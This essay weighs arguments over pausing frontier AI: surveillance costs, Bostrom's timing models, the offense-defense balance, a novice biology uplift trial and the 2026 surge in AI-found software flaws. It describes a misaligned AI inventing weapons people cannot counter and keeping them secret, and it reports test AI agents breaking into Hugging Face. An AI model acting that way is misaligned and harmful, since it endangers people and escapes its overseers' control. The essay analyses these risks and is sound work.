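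Bostrom proposes changing the order of inventions by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because easier enrichment makes bombs easier to build. Tabarrok objects that companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want the technology for power stations, would obey a ban, but North Korea and Iran would not, so the ban would mostly stop the peaceful uses. This objection is good against a ban that dangerous states can ignore, but much weaker against one that controls equipment they cannot get elsewhere.

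Tabarrok conceded in an appendix that benevolent planners could in theory make everyone better off by slowing capabilities research relative to safety research. He doubted that real governments would do this, or could tell the two kinds of research apart. His case against slowing AI therefore depends more on his doubts about governments than on the general benefits of speed.

### What a pause would have to police

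Bostrom argued that, in general, only extremely effective policing could protect a civilization from weapons that anyone can make. To show what this might involve, he imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would scan the recordings, and officers would respond to suspicious behavior. He estimated that watching the whole world would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He thought strong global governance could also be necessary, because some countries might refuse to take part.

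Tabarrok answered that such surveillance is "neither a necessary nor sufficient" response. It isn't necessary if vaccines, drugs or protective equipment can stop pandemics. It isn't sufficient because a state that can see everything doesn't have to use that power to stop them. The state could stay rich and powerful without doing so, and might even create pandemics to keep its position.

In the 2022 essay, he compared a global surveillance state to a misaligned AI. Whatever its official purpose, the state would first have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and block inventions that might create rivals. It would also want advanced AI and nuclear weapons for itself. Any group that captured the state could pursue narrower aims at everyone else's expense, with no outside power to stop it.

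Several readers complained that Tabarrok had turned Bostrom's analysis into a recommendation, and Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was sloppy. Bostrom wrote that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. He warned that a captured world government could end political progress, and he also discussed narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies sell synthetic DNA so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom, in the paper's list of policy implications, says a general defense against such weapons would need worldwide real-time surveillance. Bostrom does say this, but he is describing what a complete defense would take, and he left open whether it would be worth having.

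Tabarrok's worry about reversibility is harder to dismiss. He argued that even temporary powers are dangerous unless people have a reliable way to take them back. Bostrom suggested building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it on standby, but acknowledged that this might make oppression more likely. In a comment on Tabarrok's 2024 essay, RussellThor described a belief that the Soviet Union would have survived with the computers of 2020. Wei Dai called this speculation, and neither of them knew of a detailed argument for it. Still, a reliable way to end surveillance would be worth having even if surveillance isn't always permanent.

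Enforcing a pause on training frontier models would require far less surveillance than a panopticon, because the training takes place in large data centers that use specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could visit those sites without monitoring people's homes. Tabarrok allowed for something similar in 2022, when he wrote that agreements and monitoring had restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate international policing might contain the most obvious dangers without the overreach of a global state.

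A pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Matthew Barnett, the critic of indefinite pauses, cited evidence that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision had halved about every nine months. If both trends applied to frontier models, with the price halving every two and a half years, a model that cost $1 billion to train at the start of a pause would cost about $90 million after two years and $6,000 after ten. Inspecting large data centers would be enough at first, but eventually almost anyone could train the model. Limits on chips and research would slow this, though Barnett feared they would require a global police state.

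Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting that. Barnett was less sure, because about a quarter of the world's population already lives under closed autocracies. Even if Stein-Perlman is right, a long pause could fail. Tabarrok's argument about surveillance is therefore a serious objection to an indefinite ban, but a weak one to a pause of a year or two at identifiable sites.

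A short pause could still leave the wrong developers free to continue. In the same discussion under Tabarrok's essay, Rudi C expected politicians to choose a selective pause that let centralized powers keep developing AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who supports a pause, answered that most campaigners want it to bind the leading laboratories. But he shared the concern that the rules then under discussion might exempt the big companies that most needed to stop, and said this concern was part of why he had left OpenAI. To meet Rudi C's objection, inspections would have to include government and military sites.

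### The deaths during a one-year pause

Barnett and Kokotajlo also tried to work out how much good a pause would have to do to be justified. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 percent of the world's population died each year. If safe AI would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 57 million deaths. Barnett argued that, counting only people now alive, a one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points.

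The exact threshold is lower, because some of the people who die during the pause would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 10 percent, the threshold is about 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63 percentage points. If the chance is 50 percent, the threshold is about 0.35 points.

Kokotajlo, replying under Tabarrok's essay, thought that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the chances of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points, saving more than 800 million lives in expectation. He thought the pause worthwhile even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer. Barnett put the overall chance of doom at not much more than 10 percent, so he found it hard to see how any policy could improve the odds by that much. He thought a pause might plausibly meet the 0.7-point threshold, but he was skeptical of people's explanations of how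 it would improve safety.

Barnett's and Kokotajlo's estimates of doom explain only part of their disagreement. Even if Barnett's 10 percent is right, removing about one-sixteenth of the risk would justify a year's pause. It matters more whether researchers would learn anything important during that year. Kokotajlo thought they would plausibly learn enough to justify the pause, even if he were much more optimistic about alignment. Neither offered evidence that could settle the matter.

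The calculation also assumes that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, and that a year's pause would delay this by a full year. In practice, new treatments take time to test and distribute, and AI too weak to fall under the pause could still help researchers find some of them. The calculation further assumes that everyone who dies loses the same amount. If AI cured diseases but did not greatly extend life, the people who died during a pause would lose fewer years than the average person would, because most of them are old. If they would have lived another ten years and the average person another forty, the threshold would fall to less than 0.2 points.

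Counting future generations lowers it much further, since extinction would prevent all of them from living. But Barnett gives a lot of weight to people who already exist and does not want to sacrifice them for a slightly better chance that the species survives. The calculation also leaves out ways a pause could increase the risk, including hardware overhang and the concentration of power that Tabarrok fears.

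### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the calculation much further, considering only the interests of people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

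This figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it is of little use for judging a temporary pause. It also depends heavily on how much the promised medicine would extend life. If AI extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. Few people would risk their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left, so a cautious person might refuse both gambles.

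In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls as safety research advances, and the best time to launch is when another year of research would save no more people than would die during that year. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. But he gets the 40-year life expectancy by assuming that 2.5 percent of people die every year, more than three times the actual rate. A rate of 1 percent, which allows for some increase as today's population ages, lengthens the best delay to between eight and nine years. The simple model therefore greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait.

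His more detailed models also account for quality of life, people's preference for earlier benefits, and changes in the pace of safety research. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the weeks or months after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the system itself, and progress might stay fast for about another year before slowing. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

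The mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, called Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom favors approaching AGI faster in many of his scenarios, but he says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and notes that even very long delays could, in theory, be best for them. Kokotajlo and Bostrom can therefore agree that a short pause is most valuable near AGI while disagreeing about how quickly to get there.

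Bostrom now shares several of Tabarrok's fears about the politics of a pause. He warns that an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, and that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. He sees fewer dangers in a voluntary pause by a single leading developer, and Tabarrok's objections mostly do not apply to that kind of pause. But it could last only as long as the developer's lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months. That might be enough for the first burst of safety research after AGI arrives, but not for the year or so of fast progress he expects to follow. A longer pause would need rivals to agree, perhaps with inspectors checking that the largest AI centers in the United States and China were idle.

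## Whether defenses keep up with new means of attack

Many people want to halt AI because they fear it will let a terrorist make weapons that once only a government could make. That reason is weaker if AI helps defenders about as much as it helps attackers. Other reasons would remain, since a misaligned system could be dangerous without anyone misusing it. But defense matters there too, because many accounts of an AI takeover assume that the system would invent weapons humanity could not counter.

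In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Tabarrok imagines a social media exchange in which one person warns that AI can help anyone make a bioweapon, and another answers that they can just ask their own AI for a vaccine. Tabarrok thinks most such predictions rest on intuition, so he looks for evidence in earlier technological revolutions.

### Computers, genomes and six centuries of war

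The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of ten million since the 1970s. Hackers have not overrun everything, though someone who had foreseen this drop might have expected them to. Viruses and ransomware still exist, but they don't threaten a large share of the online economy, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, to almost five times its original size. Tabarrok thinks this roughly matches the growth of the economy plus the growing share of it that is online.

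The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable effect on the number of biological attacks or the damage they do. The share of the world's people who died in war each year varied widely from 1400 to 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Tabarrok argues that anyone who expects AI to break this pattern needs strong evidence. He expects AI to transform society as the Industrial Revolution did, but not to enable small groups to destroy countries.

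The war data are the weakest part of this argument. Ben Stewart, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that castles favored defenders until cannons made them obsolete, and machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders in the First World War until tanks helped the attackers. Tabarrok's essay does not discuss these cases. Stewart thought the cases showed that technology can shift the balance between attack and defense without changing how many people die, because many other things affect death tolls. The First World War was one of the deadliest in the data even though defenders had the advantage.

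LessWrong readers commenting on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* noted that its chart of war deaths uses a logarithmic scale, which makes large swings look small. The rate moves between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Even if the rate later returns to its average, a hundredfold rise would kill many people first, and a large enough rise would kill everyone.

Another reader there thought the internet evidence was close to circular, because people put valuable things online only if they can mostly defend them. During the Second World War, codebreakers could read an enemy's encrypted messages. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption probably no government can break. Online commerce depends on this large shift toward defenders. Without it, the internet would be smaller, but an observer could still report that attacks threatened only a small part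 of it. The shift undermines Tabarrok's claim that the balance between attack and defense rarely changes, though it also gives him an example of technology making people safer.

The genome evidence covers too short a period to show much. Sequencing has been cheap enough for a small group for only about a decade, and earlier price drops, such as from a thousand times too expensive to a hundred times, would not have enabled any attacks. Sequencing also only reads DNA, while making a virus takes laboratory skills that may not have become easier to acquire nearly as fast as sequencing became cheaper.

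### Attackers with nothing to defend

Tabarrok's tentative explanation for the stability he saw was that almost every attacker also has something to defend. An invading country must hold what it conquers, and hackers must protect their own computers. If a new technology makes attacking easier, everyone gains as an attacker but loses as a defender, so the balance of power between them may not change much.

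This explanation works for rival states but not for the person in his opening example. Wei Dai replied that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered pathogen is not also a defender. David Manheim, who had argued for a pause in the forum debate that September, accepted that the explanation might fit much of the past. He thought it made biological weapons more worrying, because attackers and defenders differ most there. If mutual vulnerability has kept the peace, that protection is lost when people who don't care about their own safety have such a weapon.

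Stewart made a similar point about cheap weapons, such as terrorists' homemade bombs, that do expensive damage or force others to buy expensive defenses. Marcel D, another commenter, wrote that the number of people a lone killer in America can shoot in a given time has risen enormously, whatever has happened in conflicts between countries. Such a change would barely show up in statistics on war deaths.

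### O'Keefe's four objections

In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) considered whether defenses would keep up in a conflict between humanity and a misaligned AI. He welcomed Tabarrok's essay and agreed that people often refer to the offense-defense balance without defining it, but he gave four reasons for finding the history less reassuring than Tabarrok did.

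**War deaths do not measure the offense-defense balance.** The term usually describes how hard it is for one state to take a particular territory from another. Deaths may rise when attackers have the advantage, because wars become more common, or when defenders do, because wars last longer. O'Keefe suggested looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four largest powers of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 percent. Attackers seem to have gained an advantage over the long run, although better transport and administration could explain much of the growth in territory.

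A brief advantage may be enough for an attacker to conquer or wipe out a society. States have often done this, and it did not help the victims if their conquerors later lost the advantage or had to defend themselves. A temporary lead also gives whoever holds it a reason to strike before it disappears. This is the strongest objection to Tabarrok's argument because it would hold even if he were right about the long-run average balance between attack and defense.

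**An AI may not need to defend against its own weapons.** States copy each other's inventions, so a state that builds a new weapon should expect to face it one day. An AI, however, could use weapons that harm only living things, such as O'Keefe's crude example of a system that makes the air unbreathable. The AI might also keep its inventions secret, or design weapons that people could not understand or operate. One LessWrong reader had noted that an AI that still needs people to run power plants and repair servers would suffer if they died, but that dependence protects people only until machines can do the work.

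**The worst wars have become deadlier.** O'Keefe wrote that no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but that several have since. If extinction is much worse than any smaller disaster, the trend in the worst wars matters more than the trend in typical ones.

O'Keefe later moved away from this last objection. Vasco Grilo compared the deadliest 15-year period in each century and found that the death rate rose three times from one century to the next and fell twice. A few enormous wars dominate such data, so an apparent rise can easily be chance. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* suggested that the rate rose because wars came to involve more of the world at once. If a country with 1 percent of the world's population loses 4.5 percent of its people in a civil war, that adds only 45 deaths per 100,000 to the global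 toll. Many countries fighting at once can produce a much higher peak even if each loses a smaller share of its people.

Grilo had also extrapolated from combat deaths since 1816 to estimate the yearly chance that a war causes human extinction. He got about 6 in 100 trillion and warned that this could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The method assumes that future weapons will resemble past ones, an assumption that people who fear AI dispute.

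### The aircraft carrier and the drones

In 2024 Tabarrok proposed a more general explanation, which applies even if attackers have nothing to lose. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears about new weapons with earlier fears that the world would run out of oil. People who predicted collapse extended the trend in oil prices but forgot that buyers would adapt. Suppose the price of oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, and a plastics maker can replace each barrel with $150 of vegetable oil. The company pays $150, so the rise to $200 is only an upper limit on its loss.

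He applies the same reasoning to attacks. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective defense that cost less than the carrier. In general, a new weapon costs the defender at most the value at risk or the price of the cheapest effective defense, whichever is lower.

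If a $300 million system would stop the drones, the navy loses $300 million instead of $10 billion, but the attackers have still forced it to spend 30,000 times what they spent. A commenter objected that Tabarrok had assumed his conclusion by supposing that countermeasures stay cheap. Tabarrok replied that new weapons can impose extra costs on defenders, and that he claimed only that people often greatly overestimate those costs. This is reasonable for most weapons, but it does not show that a cheap defense exists against any particular one.

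The navy would also compare the price of protection with its expected loss rather than the full price of the ship. If it thought the chance of an attack was 1 percent, it would rationally pay up to $100 million, so it would reject the $300 million system and accept the risk. Buyers can therefore go without effective protection against a rare catastrophe even when they could afford it.

When no affordable defense exists, the defender loses *V*. For the plastics maker, that means paying $200 for oil. For humanity facing an engineered pandemic, it could mean everyone dies, so it is not reassuring that the loss is capped at *V*. Chris Said, replying to the 2023 essay, thought defenses against many new viruses might be possible but very unpleasant. People might need hundreds of vaccines, and the immune system limits how well any broad vaccine can work. The alternatives would be isolation or sterilizing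 shared spaces with ultraviolet light, which he feared could also be harmful.

A defense can also arrive too late. Markets take years to find substitutes for oil, and some military advantages have lasted for decades. One reader of the 2023 essay said better logistics gave the Mongols a 60-year lead, and asked how much harm is done before equilibrium returns. A reader of the 2024 essay expected the balance to hold only if it shifts more slowly than each side adapts, and thought AI would shift it quickly.

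AI can leave defenders worse off even if it speeds up both sides. Suppose criminals need 30 days to build an attack on a newly published software flaw, and companies need 20 days to install the fix, so the companies are safe. If AI cuts the criminals' time to 3 days but the companies' time only to 10, because people must test each change, the companies are exposed for a week.

Tabarrok's presidential example depends on being able to learn from failure. Four American presidents have been assassinated, but the country survived each time and could protect later presidents better. A defense built after the first disaster is useless if that disaster kills everyone. For the same reason, Tabarrok's argument about the pace of invention works only if antidotes are cheap and ready in time.

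### A trial with laboratory novices

Experiments can partly test whether AI already makes biological attacks easier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks modeled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They gave 77 participants internet access and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and gave the other 76 internet access only.

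Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others) and generally got further through the procedures before stopping. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

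The result supports Tabarrok's suspicion that people overestimate how much a new technology helps attackers. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. But so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and the models date from the summer of 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since. The trial also did not cover people who already have laboratory skills.

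It also left out AI's effect on defense. To test the answer from Tabarrok's imagined exchange, researchers would need to know how much AI shortens the time from identifying a new virus to vaccinating most of the world.

### The flood of software flaws in 2026

Software is a better case for defenders, because a flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, noted that progress in AI would in effect increase the number of flaws people can find. In their simple models of cyberattacks, more investment by both sides favors attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

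Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which on average number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). As better tools raise *p* for both sides, this number rises from 9 when *p* is 10 percent to 25 at 50 percent, then falls to 9 at 90 percent and about 1 at 99 percent. Even at 99 percent, an attacker who needs just one usable flaw has a 63 percent chance of having one.

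AI sped up this process in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them since Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April. By 13 November, more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed that year, over twice the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft published 975 security advisories in September and 1,415 in October, up from about 100 a month before June.

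Published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, but additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used rose only 37 percent, Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Attackers had already used only one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* describes a study by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws.

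These figures fit Tabarrok's theory fairly well, because a new capability appeared and defenders spent heavily to limit the damage. But the figures are incomplete. The government list includes only confirmed attacks, and only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic reported from its Project Glasswing had led to published entries when VulnCheck counted them. The number of flaws attackers use also still rose by 37 percent. The flaws AI finds may be worse than average, too. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports Google's finding that they more often let an attacker run commands on a computer remotely.

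The defenders' main problem is time. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that 71 percent of attacks using published flaws begin within a week of publication. Each fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, and Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, describes an AI tool designed to use such clues. Companies that wait to test a fix therefore take a bigger risk than before, but Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, link rushing to install fixes with a greater risk of glitches. They describe a series of failures in November at companies and agencies including Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration, some of which seemed to come from updates or security fixes. The Trump administration said there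 was no sign that attackers had caused the failures.

So far AI has not replaced older methods of attack. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 found AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. Phishing, which tricks people into giving away access, remained the most common way in among the cases described in *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026). But Google has caught an attacker planning to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a wide scale, using an attack it believes AI helped develop. The company says in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it may have prevented the attack. Attackers are also no longer always people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

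Experts disagree about whether the surge will last. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect it to level off once AI has worked through old code, and Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the number of fixes has peaked. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, warned in November that a larger wave was months away and that there would not be time to fix critical infrastructure. The surge is more likely to level off if AI capabilities stay roughly where they are. A stronger model could find flaws that today's models miss, and companies keep writing new code.

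A pause on training stronger models would not take the existing ones away from attackers. It would give companies time to install fixes before the next model could be used to find more flaws, but it would also deny defenders that model's help. The delay helps defenders more when their main difficulty is installing fixes rather than finding flaws, as it was in 2026.
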